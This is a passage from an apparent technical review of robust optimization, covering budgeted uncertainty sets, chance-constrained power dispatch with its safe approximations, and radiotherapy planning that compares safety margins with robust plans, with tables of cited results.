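The diversified portfolio has the same weakness. Its lowest simulated return was 1.125, but if a market crash pushed all 150 stocks to the bottom of their ranges, the portfolio would return only 1.014, compared with 1.127 for Stock 1 alone.

Bertsimas and Sim offer a version of the method for correlated data. In this version, each coefficient's error is a weighted sum of independent sources, and Γ limits the number of sources that take their worst values. The same bound holds, with the number of sources in place of the number of coefficients. If the scale is the only source, Γ has to be 1, which again gives full protection and a price of robustness of 6.3%.

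A smaller shared error still has a noticeable effect. Suppose 2 percentage points of each item's possible 10% error come from the scale and the other 8 are independent. The model then has 201 sources of error, and the scale matters far more than any other. The vehicle can safely take about 95.5 items, and the price of robustness rises from 2.3% to 3.1%. Modeling the shared error helps only if the planner knows about its source and can estimate its effect on each coefficient.

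The symmetry of the weight errors matters just as much. If items can weigh up to 10% more than estimated but never less, and every excess in that range is equally likely, the average item weighs 1.05. The 96.6 items then weigh about 101.4 on average, and the vehicle is almost always overloaded. Optimization can produce this kind of bias by itself. When the estimates are noisy measurements, the items that look light enough to take are disproportionately those whose weights were underestimated.

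### Choosing the set from data

Planners often have a list of past observations rather than known error ranges. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, remark that after more than 20 years there was still no principled way to turn such a list into a budgeted set. Their method, for problems with uncertain costs, finds the factor α by which the observed costs must grow to cover the set, and the factor β (unrelated to the protection function) by which the set must grow to cover the observations. The plan's worst cost over the observations is then at most αβ times the lowest achievable. In their illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the plan's worst cost is at most 56% above the lowest achievable.

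In practice the plans did much better than that. Fairbrother and colleagues generated 500 sets of correlated costs, and the plans from a simple covering rule were nearly optimal. Results were similar in tests on travel times from 1,318 Chicago street segments. This is encouraging because the budgeted set does not explicitly represent correlation. However, the researchers judged the plans on the same observations they had used to build the sets, so the results do not show how well the plans would handle new data. The guarantees also weakened as the number of costs or observations grew.

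A budgeted set can also be more pessimistic than its size suggests. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, generated 20 random road networks in which up to three roads could be badly delayed. In 19 of them, the worst travel time on the robust route was longer than the worst travel time for a driver who knew the delays in advance, by an average of 39%. This gap does not arise in the loading example because the loader can take fractions of items, whereas a driver has to choose a single route.

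The gap arises because the delays that are worst for the robust route may leave another good route clear. Sturt proves that under certain conditions, which six of the networks met, these delays do not slow the best informed driver at all. An emergency dispatcher who believes that a flood has slowed every route can rule out such cases. The robust route stays the same, but it may then come with a much better guarantee.

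*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* shows that a budgeted plan can look very different depending on the benchmark. In its model, Γ limits the share of hourly electricity prices that can turn out badly. The price of robustness reached about 14% at Γ = 28% and levelled off at about 15%. The study suggests Γ = 8% as a moderate choice because it removes about half of the "downside premium". This premium is the amount by which a plan's average cost in the worst 5% of simulations exceeds its own cost at forecast prices.

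| Γ | Cost at forecast prices | Mean simulated cost | Mean of the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $5.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 8% | $5.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 40% | $5.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

The premium shrinks mainly because the protected plans have a higher starting cost. They cost more than the unprotected plan both on average and in the worst 5% of simulations, so the only benefit of protection in these simulations was a more predictable bill. The simulated prices were fairly mild, since even the unprotected plan cost less on average than it did at forecast prices. A long slump in the price of exported electricity might have favoured the protected plans.

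## Power dispatch under chance constraints and the excess cost of safe approximations

The loader who set Γ = 33.9 wanted to keep the chance of overloading below 1%. If each item's weight is equally likely to be anywhere within 10% of its estimate, and the errors are independent, the actual chance is below one in a million. Part of the 2.3% price of robustness therefore comes from protection beyond what the 1% limit requires.

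A safe approximation is an easier constraint that guarantees a chance constraint holds but may be stricter than necessary. Over-satisfaction is the amount by which a plan's actual violation probability falls below the permitted one. Power dispatch, the task of deciding how much each power station should produce, is well suited to measuring the cost of over-satisfaction because researchers have solved the same dispatch problems both with standard approximations and with methods tuned to hit the permitted probability.

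### Why planners replace chance constraints

A chance constraint is hard to handle even when the planner knows the distribution of the data, partly because the set of acceptable plans may not be convex, so a blend of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable. Suppose a loader accepts a 1% chance of overloading and can carry sand, gravel or a mixture. Sand and gravel each have a 1% chance of being so wet that even half a load is too heavy, but this never happens to both on the same day. A full load of either fails 1% of the time, which is allowed, but a half-and-half load fails 2% of the time.

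Computers solve convex problems reliably because a plan that no small change can improve is also the best plan overall. Without convexity, a search can stop at a plan that is only better than its neighbours. Jiang and Xie (2020) note in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* that even checking whether a plan satisfies the constraint can be hard. The probability depends on all the uncertain numbers together, and estimating a small probability by simulation takes many draws.

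### The exact formula and its substitutes

The exception is when the errors are independent and normal. The chance constraint is then equivalent to the ellipsoidal constraint, with Ω set to the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. This constraint is convex for any ε up to 50%. For ε = 1%, Ω is 2.33, which leaves room for 98.7 items in the loading example, at a price of 0.9%. The weight errors in that example are uniform, but the sum of nearly 100 of them is very close to normal.

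For other distributions, several common substitutes for the chance constraint replace a step function with a convex curve. Let Z be the amount by which a plan exceeds its limit, so that Z is negative when the plan is safe. The probability of violation is the average of a step function that is 1 when Z is positive and 0 otherwise. This step destroys convexity. If a convex curve lies on or above the step everywhere, its average is at least the probability of violation, so any plan that keeps this average below 1% satisfies the chance constraint.

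Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) uses the hinge max(0, 1 + Z/c), where the solver chooses the positive number c. The resulting constraint requires Z to average at most zero over the worst 1% of cases. According to Jiang and Xie, researchers had regarded CVaR as the best convex approximation for more than a decade. In the loading example, CVaR needs a buffer of 2.67 standard deviations instead of 2.33, which raises the price of robustness from 0.9% to 1.0%.

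The excess is small here because the normal distribution has thin tails. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that the excess from CVaR stays bounded however strict the reliability target, and is larger for heavier tails. For a normal error, the CVaR buffer is 15% larger than the exact one at a permitted violation probability of 1%, and 6% larger at 0.01%. If the probability of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t³, the CVaR buffer is 50% larger than the exact one at any target.

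The Bernstein approximation, which Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro proposed in 2006, uses the exponential curve exp(Z/c). This curve lies further above the step than the best hinge does, but it is much easier to work with because, when the errors are independent, its average splits into a product with one factor for each error. This avoids computing a probability over 200 uncertain weights at once. For uniform errors, a buffer of √(2 ln(1/ε)) standard deviations is enough. At ε = 1%, the buffer is 3.03 standard deviations and the price of robustness is 1.2%.

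A planner may know only that each error averages zero and stays within 10%. The worst such error is always at one extreme or the other, so its standard deviation is 10%, compared with 5.8% for a uniform error. The same argument then gives an ellipsoidal bound with Ω = 3.03, measured in units of the largest possible error. For uniform errors, this is about 5.25 standard deviations, almost the same buffer as the earlier ellipsoidal load of 97 items. The price of robustness is 2.0%.

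Someone who knows only the mean and standard deviation of the total weight can use the parabola (1 + Z/c)², which gives a version of Chebyshev's inequality. The buffer is √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, or 9.95 here, and the price of robustness is 3.8%. The same buffer is exact for a distributionally robust chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a chosen collection, here all those with the given mean and standard deviation.

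| Constraint in the loading example | Items | Price | Actual chance of overloading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal formula | 98.7 | 0.9% | 1% |
| CVaR | 98.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Bernstein, uniform errors | 98.3 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Ellipsoidal bound, Ω = 3.03 | 97.0 | 2.0% | below one in a million |
| Budgeted bound, Γ = 33.9 | 96.6 | 2.3% | below one in a million |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 94.4 | 3.8% | practically zero |
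| Interval protection | 90.9 | 6.3% | zero |

A loader who wants 99% safety has to give up 0.9%. Anything beyond that is the excess cost of the approximation, which makes up more than half of the price of robustness for both the ellipsoidal and the budgeted bound. The excess provides more safety than the loader specified. Limiting the chance of overloading to one in a million would mean giving up 1.8% even with the normal formula, so the ellipsoidal load is close to the best one for the safety it actually provides.

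Whether the excess is avoidable also depends on what the loader knows. The 3.8% price is excessive if the loader knows that the errors are uniform and independent, but no smaller buffer can guarantee 99% if the loader knows only their mean and standard deviation.

### Recovering the excess

The simplest remedy is to shrink the buffer until the simulated probability of violation reaches the permitted level. In the loading example this recovers the whole excess, because every constraint in the table leads to loading the most valuable items up to some number. With many constraints, the approximation may also divide the protection badly among them, and shrinking all the buffers together won't fix that.

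In ALSO-X, a method that Ahmed, Luedtke, Song and Xie proposed in 2017, the planner picks a target cost and solves a convex problem to find the plan within that cost whose average violation is smallest. The planner then counts how often this plan fails. If it fails no more often than permitted, the planner lowers the target, and otherwise raises it, halving the remaining range each time. Jiang and Xie proved that the result is at least as good as the CVaR plan when the constraints and the set of possible decisions are convex. CVaR can do better when decisions must be whole numbers.

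The tests of ALSO-X used a problem much like the loading example, with a capacity of 100 and 20 to 100 items that could be taken in fractions. ALSO-X plans were worth about 4% to 8% more than CVaR plans, and plans from a refined version were worth about 5% to 10% more. On a problem with a quadratic constraint, ALSO-X improved on CVaR by 1% to 3%.

These gains are far larger than the 0.1 points that separate CVaR from the exact formula in the loading example. The item weights in the test ranged from 1 to 50, so their standard deviation was 57% of the mean, compared with 5.8% in the loading example, and the vehicle could hold only a few items' worth of weight. The buffer took up a large part of the capacity, so making it 25% too large matters. For a load spread evenly over ten such items, CVaR and the exact constraint differ by about 5%, according to a rough normal calculation. *On the Concept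 of an Optimal Portfolio of Uncertain Flexible Loads* (2026) applies ALSO-X to the problem of how much flexibility a group of electricity consumers can reliably offer.

### Scenarios in place of a distribution

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced, needs no formula for the distribution. The planner draws N sets of data, or takes them from past records, and finds the best plan that is feasible for all of them. A sufficient number of scenarios is

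N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/σ) + n),

where n is the number of decisions and σ is the accepted chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the plan misses its target.

Suppose the loader decides only how many of the most valuable items to take, so n = 1. With ε = 1% and σ = 0.01%, the formula requires 2,043 scenarios. The load must be safe in the heaviest of them, so the price is typically about 1.3%. On average, the load fails about 0.05% of the time, a twentieth of the permitted rate. A sharper result by Campi and Simone Garatti reduces the number of scenarios to 917 and the price to about 1.2%. If the loader treats the fraction of each of the 200 items as a separate decision, the formula requires about 41,800 scenarios.

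Most scenarios have no effect on the plan. *Accelerating Chance-constrained SCED via Scenario Compression* (2024) defines a support scenario as one whose removal would lower the optimal cost. The guarantee allows for as many support scenarios as decisions, but real problems often have far fewer. The plan then fails much less often than the guarantee implies, because its average failure rate is roughly the number of support scenarios divided by the total number of scenarios, N.

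### Many limits at once

A grid operator wants every line and generator to stay within its limits at the same time. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that any of them fails to do so. Planners usually replace it with a separate constraint on each limit, using the union bound, also called the Boole or Bonferroni inequality. Under this bound, the chance that at least one limit is violated is at most the sum of the individual chances. With 100 limits and a 1% target for the chance of any violation, the planner can allow each limit a 0.01% chance of being violated.

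For a fleet of 100 vehicles like the one in the loading example, the union bound raises the buffer from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations and the price of robustness from 0.9% to 1.4%. If the vehicles' errors are independent, almost all of the increase is necessary. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the vehicles all fail together or not at all, and the smaller buffer would have been enough. The union bound also reserves part of the permitted risk for limits that are never in danger of being violated.

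*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Electricity Imbalance* (2024) splits a joint chance constraint with the union bound, then replaces each part with a CVaR constraint that must hold for the worst distribution in a set. Each of these approximations can add to the excess cost.

### Measured costs in power grids

Grid operators normally reset the output of their power stations every 15 minutes to an hour, using a forecast of demand and wind. Between resets, each station covers a fixed share of any imbalance. If the wind differs from the forecast, some lines may carry more power than they are rated for, and a line that stays overloaded too long will overheat and shut down.

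Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, limited the probability of overload on each line separately. They assumed independent, normal wind errors, so they could use the normal formula, and they optimized both the stations' planned outputs and the proportions in which the stations respond to those errors. They tested the method on a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 buses (junctions where lines, stations or consumers connect) and 18 wind farms supplying 20% of the power. Under the standard dispatch, two lines were overloaded half the time and another a third of the time. The chance-constrained dispatch cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200, to about 0.25%, and raised the cost by less than 1%.

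A run on another version of the Polish grid suggests that protection was so cheap because many dispatches cost almost the same, and the difficulty is finding a safe one. The algorithm starts by ignoring the random part of the flows, then adds protection where it finds violations. The first plan cost 7.0933 million and the final one 7.0965 million, an increase of less than 0.05%. On a 39-bus network, the right changes were not obvious, because the stations whose output changed most were not clearly related to the overloaded lines.

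On the same network, Bienstock and colleagues compared the chance-constrained dispatch with turning down the wind farms, as some operators do. With wind at 30% of supply, the chance-constrained plan cost 264,000. The standard dispatch was acceptably safe only after they cut wind to 5%, and it then cost about 1,275,000. They call the comparison crude, and it counts wind power as free.

For each line, the normal formula adds no excess cost if the wind errors are normal and independent, but it does not limit the probability that at least one line is overloaded. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn, Roald and colleagues, 2019) studies that joint probability. It cites earlier work by Roald and others in which separate constraints also kept the joint probability low because of the structure of the dispatch problem.

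Peña-Ordieres and colleagues compared the scenario approach with a tuned method on standard test networks, permitting a joint violation probability of 5%. The tuned method replaced the step function with a smooth curve and then adjusted the limit until the plan's simulated violation probability was 5%. The table gives average costs as increases over the nominal plan, with 200 scenarios for the tuned method. The variance of the forecast errors is five times as large in the second 118-bus case as in the first.

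| Network | Violations, nominal plan | Price, tuned plan | Price, scenario plan | Violations, scenario plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 buses | 6.1% | 4.2% | 21.3% | 0.7% |
| 57 buses | 61.8% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 118 buses, small errors | 88.6% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 118 buses, larger errors | 94.3% | 5.9% | 11.6% | 0.4% |

The scenario plans violated the limits about a tenth as often as permitted, which made them 16.4%, 0.7%, 0.3% and 5.4% more expensive than the tuned plans. The tuned plans are the best known solutions in this comparison but are not provably optimal. The excess cost accounts for 80% of the scenario plan's price of robustness in the smallest network and 12% in the 118-bus network with small errors. Exceeding the required safety by a similar amount can therefore add almost nothing to the cost or a great deal, depending on how much slack the network has.

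The averages make the scenario approach look better than it is, because they leave out 11 of 40 runs in which no plan satisfied all the scenarios. The tuned method found a plan in every run. Only one of its plans, based on just 100 scenarios, missed the 5% target, with violations of 7.9%. An approximation that is too strict can therefore have no solution even when the original problem has one.

The comparison favours the tuned method in another respect, because the tuning used simulations from the true distribution, while the scenario approach had only its sample of 516 scenarios for the smallest network and 2,998 for the 118-bus network with small errors. Some of the measured excess cost therefore comes from limited data, and the rest comes from the generality of the guarantee. In that 118-bus case, a violation rate of 0.3% implies that about nine scenarios shaped the plan, whereas the sample-size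 formula allowed for more than 60.

In *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy*, Brock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave all their methods the same limited data. They illustrate the problem with a 14-bus network that has two renewable generators. The nominal plan takes all conventional power from the cheapest station and leaves the others at zero, where they cannot reduce output if there is more wind than expected. This plan breaks a limit about half the time. Under their method, an operator who has 100 past observations and wants 90% reliability needs a plan that keeps within the limits in 98 of them, since the sample may not be representative. The resulting plan runs the other stations at a low level so that they can reduce output when necessary.

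In the main 14-bus test, Brock and colleagues gave each method 200 observations and checked the resulting plans on 10,000 new draws. Plans from their own method and from a CVaR method failed less often than permitted and saved a significant part of the extra cost of full protection over the nominal plan. Plans from an optimized union bound method, which used only the mean and variance of the errors, never failed, whatever violation rate the researchers permitted. They cost at least 0.6% more than a plan that was feasible for all of 10,000 sampled scenarios, even though they were allowed to fail occasionally.

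In a version of the test with more realistic physics, another method cost more than full protection at strict targets. It required the constraint to hold for all distributions within a small distance of the observed one, but enclosed those distributions in an ellipsoid to simplify the calculation. On a 300-bus network, Brock and colleagues compared only their own method with CVaR, and the two again performed similarly.

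A cruder method can be justified if it is faster, because an operator may have only 15 minutes to find a solution. The union-bound method was the fastest in the 14-bus test. On the 118-bus network with small errors, the tuned method of Peña-Ordieres and colleagues took an average of 19 minutes with 1,000 scenarios, but less than a minute and a half with 200. A faster method does not always give worse results, however. Brock and colleagues' method was about ten times as fast as CVaR. In *Bilevel Transmission Expansion Planning with Joint Chance-Constrained Dispatch* (2025), a newer linear approximation solved grid-expansion problems about 6 to 27 times as fast as a CVaR method.

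Reliability can also cost much more than it does in these grids. *Risk-Aware Unit Commitment in District Heating Networks* (2026) compares chance-constrained schedules for heating plants with schedules that penalize severe shortages. On new data, the chance-constrained schedules had about a tenth of the shortage of the most cautious penalized schedule but cost several times as much.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

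Measured over-satisfaction depends on the assumed distribution, which may be wrong. A planner can reasonably argue that a plan with a calculated violation probability of 0.3% may be appropriately cautious if the true probability is 4%.

Bienstock and colleagues tested how much such mistakes affect their exact formula, using a 2,209-bus model of the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the north-western United States. They kept planned flows two standard deviations below each line's limit, which permits overloads 2.27% of the time, then drew the wind from other distributions. The highest overload probability on any line ranged from 1.3% to 4.6%, with the worst result coming from a strongly skewed distribution. Heavy tails did little harm, and in some cases lines exceeded their limits less often than permitted.

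Errors in the forecast itself mattered more. The worst line was overloaded almost 6% of the time when the true standard deviations were 25% higher than assumed, and 15% of the time when the average wind was off by 25%.

We can calculate how much a safe approximation would have helped for one line, assuming that its planned flow is as high as its buffer allows and that the errors are normally distributed.

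| Buffer for a permitted 2.27% | Forecast correct | Standard deviation 25% too low | Average wind 25% off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal formula, 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 5.5% | 15% |
| CVaR, 2.37 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 8% |
| Bernstein, 2.75 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4% |

The Bernstein buffer covers all of the error in the standard deviation and most of the error in the mean. So the reply is persuasive when the planner has misjudged the size of independent errors.

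It is much weaker when the errors share a cause. In the loading example, the faulty scale's error is equally likely to be anything between −10% and +10%. The load from the normal formula is then too heavy 43% of the time, and the ellipsoidal load is too heavy 35% of the time, although its price of robustness is more than twice as high.

The amount of extra protection also depends little on how reliable the forecast is. In the networks of Peña-Ordieres and colleagues, the scenario approach added between 0.3% and 16.4% to the cost, depending on the network and the number of decisions. A planner who distrusts the distribution can protect against errors in it directly. Bienstock and colleagues describe a version of their method that allows the means and variances of the wind to lie anywhere in an uncertainty set, so the planner decides which forecasting errors to cover.

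Better statistics may make some of this protection unnecessary. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes fitting distributions directly to the combinations of forecast errors that enter each constraint. In tests on the 20% of the data held back from fitting, the worst violation rates were consistently lower than with the usual fitting method. The tests included one set of heavy-tailed errors and one of skewed errors from the Nordic power market.

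Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a distributionally robust plan may have a lower expected cost on new data than the nominal plan, but that this is not guaranteed and any advantage is likely to be small. They argue that planners should treat robustness as a separate goal and measure it by how quickly a plan's expected cost rises as the true distribution moves away from the assumed one. For some common sets of distributions, this sensitivity is the standard deviation of the plan's cost. Plotting it against expected cost shows the planner where a little more robustness adds little to expected cost and where it adds a lot.

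## Radiotherapy plans: safety margins against robust optimization

Radiotherapy planners have long handled uncertainty by irradiating a margin of tissue around the tumour. The margin exposes healthy organs to more radiation, which can cause lasting harm.

A radiotherapy plan sets the intensities of many narrow beams, called beamlets, that enter the body from several directions. The dose in each small block of tissue (a voxel), measured in grays (Gy), is a weighted sum of these intensities, so many planning problems are linear programs. The tumour must receive the prescribed dose, usually over several weeks of daily sessions, while organs at risk, such as the lungs or the bladder, should receive as little as possible.

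### Why margins suit photons better than protons

The clinical target is the tissue that needs the full dose. It may not be where the planning scan showed it, because the patient is breathing or is lying a few millimetres out of place (a setup error). Planners traditionally add a safety margin on all sides of the clinical target and prescribe the full dose to the whole enlarged region, called the planning target.

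A common formula for the width of the margin is 2.5Σ + 0.7σ, according to *A Review of the Robust Optimization Process and Advances with Monte Carlo*. Σ is the typical size of systematic errors, which repeat in every session, and σ is the typical size of random errors, which vary from day to day. If both are 1.5 mm, the margin is 4.8 mm. Systematic errors have the larger coefficient because they push the same edge of the tumour out of the beam every day, while random errors only blur the dose.

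A margin works if the dose stays fixed in space when the patient moves. Fredriksson and Bokrantz (2018), in *The scenario-based generalization of radiation therapy margins*, explain that this assumption is often accurate enough for photon (X-ray) treatment in regions of fairly even density, such as the pelvis, but less so in the lung. It can fail badly for protons. A proton releases most of its energy at the end of its path, in the Bragg peak (*A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning*, 2025). The depth of the peak depends on the tissue in front of it, so a small shift that brings a rib into the beam's path also moves the dose. Planners also cannot calculate the stopping depth exactly from a scan, and the resulting mistake is called a range error. Unkelbach, Alber and colleagues (2018), in *Robust radiotherapy planning*, add that the doses from different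 proton beams can become misaligned, which margins generally cannot prevent.

Fredriksson and Bokrantz simulated this with two proton beams at right angles. A shift along one beam's direction hardly changes where that beam deposits its dose, but it displaces the other beam's dose. In the plan with a margin, each beam delivered high doses where the other delivered low ones. When the patient moved by up to 1 cm, doses within the target ranged from 90% to 135% of the prescription. The nominal antenna failed in a similar way, because its large terms had to cancel precisely. Plans that directly accounted for the shifts used more even beams, kept the target dose close to 100% in every case, and delivered less radiation overall.

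These plans came from robust optimization over a list of error scenarios. The usual version in proton therapy is minimax planning, which looks for the plan whose worst scenario is least bad:

minimize over x the maximum over s of Σ wᵢfᵢ(d(x, s)).

Here x is the list of beam intensities, s is a scenario, and d(x, s) is the resulting dose. Each fᵢ is a penalty for too little dose in the target or too much in an organ, and wᵢ is its weight. In the lung cancer study *Mitigation of the Interplay Effects of Combining 4D Robust With Layer Repainting*, the scenarios included shifts of 5 mm in six directions, proton ranges 3.5% too long or too short, and ten phases of the breathing cycle.

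### A margin as the robust plan for the largest uncertainty set

Bortfeld, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Management of Motion Uncertainty in Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy*, worked out exactly how a margin relates to robust optimization, for lung tumours that move as the patient breathes. They divided the breathing cycle into phases. Scans show the position of the tumour in each phase, but the share of time that the patient will spend in each phase is uncertain. Over many sessions, the dose to a voxel averages out to

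Σ pₖdₖ,

where pₖ is the share of time in phase k and dₖ is the dose the voxel would receive if the patient stayed in phase k throughout.

The nominal plan assumes that during treatment the patient will spend exactly the same share of time in each breathing phase as in one planning session. Suppose that session shows 60% of the time near exhale and 40% near inhale, and a voxel at the edge of the tumour needs 72 Gy. A plan can give the voxel 78 Gy at exhale and only 63 Gy at inhale, because the weighted average is 72 Gy. If the patient then spends half the time near inhale, the voxel receives only 70.5 Gy.

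In the robust plan, each share can lie between a lower limit lₖ and an upper limit uₖ, as long as the shares add up to 1. In the worst case for a voxel, as much time as possible shifts from phases where it receives a high dose to phases where it receives a low one. If the inhale share in the example can reach 50%, raising the inhale dose from 63 to 66 Gy is enough.

There are infinitely many possible breathing patterns, but duality again reduces them to a few linear constraints, as it did for the budgeted set. In a slightly rearranged form, the constraints for one voxel are

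q + Σ sₖ ≥ 72, sₖ ≤ lₖ(dₖ − q), sₖ ≤ uₖ(dₖ − q).

The solver finds q, the sₖ and the beam intensities together. Phases with a dose above q get their smallest share of time, and those with a dose below q get their largest.

Bortfeld and colleagues proved that a margin is the robust plan for the largest possible uncertainty set, in which each phase's share of the time can be anything from 0 to 1. For each phase, this set includes a breathing pattern that stays in that phase the whole time, so a robust plan must give every tumour voxel at least 72 Gy in each phase. Conversely, if a voxel receives at least 72 Gy in each phase, every weighted average of those doses is also at least 72 Gy. The robust plans are therefore exactly those that deliver the full dose in every phase, which is how Bortfeld and colleagues define a margin. If the limits do not let the shares vary at all, the robust plan is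 the nominal plan.

A full margin is therefore necessary only for a patient who might hold their breath at full inhale through the whole treatment. Narrower limits either reduce the dose to healthy tissue or leave it unchanged. The proof applies to margins that cover the whole range of motion. A margin based on a formula such as 2.5Σ + 0.7σ depends on an assumption about the distribution of errors and is usually smaller.

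### Lung dose with and without protection

To measure the difference, Bortfeld and colleagues planned treatment for a tumour in the lower left lung, with five beam directions and 1,625 beamlets. They required a tumour dose between 72 and 79.2 Gy and minimized the total dose to healthy tissue. They used breathing records from four patients to set the limits on the shares, then tested the plans on records from a fifth. The table gives averages over 78 of the fifth patient's records.

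| Plan | Lowest dose in the tumour | Dose to the left lung | Dose to all healthy tissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 67.7 Gy | 17.4 Gy | 9.0 Gy |
| Robust | 71.4 Gy | 18.2 Gy | 9.4 Gy |
| Margin | 72.0 Gy | 20.4 Gy | 10.2 Gy |

The robust plan delivers about 5% more dose to the lung than the nominal plan, and the margin plan delivers 17% more. The dose to all healthy tissue, which the optimization minimized, is 4% higher in the robust plan and 12% higher in the margin plan. The lung figure is probably more useful medically, because the average lung dose predicts complications well.

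The robust plan closes 85% of the gap in tumour dose between the nominal and margin plans, with 28% of the margin plan's extra lung dose. It falls slightly short of 72 Gy because the fifth patient sometimes breathed in ways that the other four patients' records did not cover. The shortfall affected less than 0.6% of the tumour on average, and Bortfeld and colleagues consider it clinically acceptable. They do not accept the nominal plan, which underdosed more than 4% of the tumour.

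Turning up all the beams could also repair the nominal plan. Matching the robust plan's lowest tumour dose would take 5.4% more intensity and bring the lung dose to 18.3 Gy, slightly above the robust plan's 18.2 Gy. In another experiment, which held out a different patient's breathing data for testing, the nominal plan's lowest tumour dose was only 64.3 Gy. The same repair would bring the lung dose to 19.2 Gy, compared with 18.0 Gy for the robust plan. So for the same lowest tumour dose, the robust plan gives the lung less radiation than this crude repair, which would also make the hottest spots in the tumour hotter.

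All the experiments used the same patient's anatomy, and the breathing records came from a marker on the patient's body rather than from the tumour. The price of robustness may well differ for a tumour of another size or in another position.

An earlier test suggested a much larger advantage for robust optimization over margins. *A robust approach to IMRT optimization* (Chan, Bortfeld and Tsitsiklis, 2006) simulated a one-dimensional strip of tissue with a 10 cm tumour in the middle and 10 cm of normal tissue on either side. The robust plan delivered 38% less dose to normal tissue than the margin plan, whereas in the clinical case the reduction in lung dose was 11%.

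| Plan for the phantom | Dose to normal tissue | Dose to the whole phantom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 31 | 85 |
| Robust | 62 | 91 |
| Margin | 100 | 100 |

The phantom's geometry probably explains much of the difference. Its only normal tissue lies beside the tumour, where a margin adds dose. It omits the tissue in front of the tumour, which the beam must cross under any plan. A real patient also receives that unavoidable dose, which makes the relative saving smaller.

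The price of robustness also depends heavily on which tissue is counted. For the whole phantom, whose dose the plans minimized, the price is 7% for the robust plan and 17% for the margin plan. For normal tissue alone, it is 97% and 218%. The extra radiation is the same in both calculations, but the percentages for normal tissue are larger because the nominal plan delivers very little dose there.

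### The price as a probability of complications

Van de Water, van Dam and colleagues (2016), in *The price of robustness; impact of worst-case optimization*, converted dose into the probability of three complications: a dry mouth, difficulty swallowing and swelling of the larynx. These probabilities show how much harm a patient can expect, which percentages of dose do not. They made minimax proton plans for 20 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat. The treatment covered one side of the neck in half of the patients and both sides in the other half.

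The researchers varied the setup error that each plan had to withstand from 1 to 7 mm, and the range error from 1% to 7% (plus 1 mm). The table gives the average increase in complication probability, in percentage points, over the 1 mm or 1% setting.

| Setup error covered | Increase | Range error covered | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 mm | 1.9 | 3% | 0.4 |
| 5 mm | 4.4 | 5% | 0.8 |
| 7 mm | 7.5 | 7% | 1.2 |

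Each extra millimetre of protection against setup errors adds more risk than the one before, from about 1 percentage point at the low end to about 1.5 at the high end. Protection against range errors adds much less. Van de Water and colleagues conclude that clinics treating these cancers should prioritise reducing setup errors over reducing range errors. Setup protection had the most significant effect in patients treated on both sides of the neck. The baseline plans already had a little protection, so the added risk relative to a fully nominal plan would be somewhat higher.

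The price of robustness for a patient depends on how accurately the clinic can position them. In *Robustness Recipes for Minimax Robust Optimization in Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy* (2016), van der Voort, van de Water, Perkó and their co-workers derived formulas for the protection needed in the same type of cancer. They required that 98% of the clinical target receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose in at least 98% of simulated treatments. They tuned the minimax settings to meet this chance constraint, much as Peña-Ordieres and colleagues tuned their dispatch plans.

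If systematic and random setup errors both have a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, the formulas give a setting of 4.2 mm for treatment on one side of the neck and 3.3 mm for both sides. Interpolation between the rows of the table suggests that these settings would add roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points to the probability of complications. With standard deviations of 1 mm, the settings would fall to 3.1 and 2.6 mm, which would lower that probability by around 1 percentage point. When van der Voort and colleagues tested the formulas on 18 patients, 34 of 36 plans met the 98% requirement, and the other two reached 97.8% and 97.9%.

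### Newer comparisons with margins

Most newer studies compare robust plans with margin plans rather than with nominal ones. They therefore measure how much robust optimization improves on margins, not the price of robustness. Like the lung and throat studies, they compare planned or simulated doses, and none followed patients to see whose tumours returned or who suffered complications.

Kiselev, Chernyaev and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of robust optimization in comparison with PTV‐based planning approach*, made two proton plans for each of eight patients with brain tumours, one with a safety margin and one with robust optimization. Both methods allowed for setup errors of 3 mm and range errors of 3.5%. They then tested each plan with six shifts of 4 mm and two range errors, which gave 64 error scenarios per method. The robust plan delivered the full dose to a larger share of the target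 in 57 of the 64.

They also measured conformity, which is how closely the high-dose region fits the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Robust plans had better conformity at 95% of the prescribed dose in all 64 scenarios. For the original plans without errors, the robust plans were also better by the article's own definition, with a median of 0.51 against 0.41 for the margin plans, although the article describes the margin plans as superior on this measure. If the 95% dose covered the whole target, the high-dose region was about 2.4 times the size of the target in the margin plans and 2.0 times in the robust plans. The margin plans did have a more even dose within the target.

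In this study, robust optimization protected the tumour dose better while irradiating less tissue. The evidence is limited, though, because Kiselev and colleagues selected tumours at least 20 mm from any organ at risk or air cavity, where protecting the tumour dose hardly conflicts with sparing organs.

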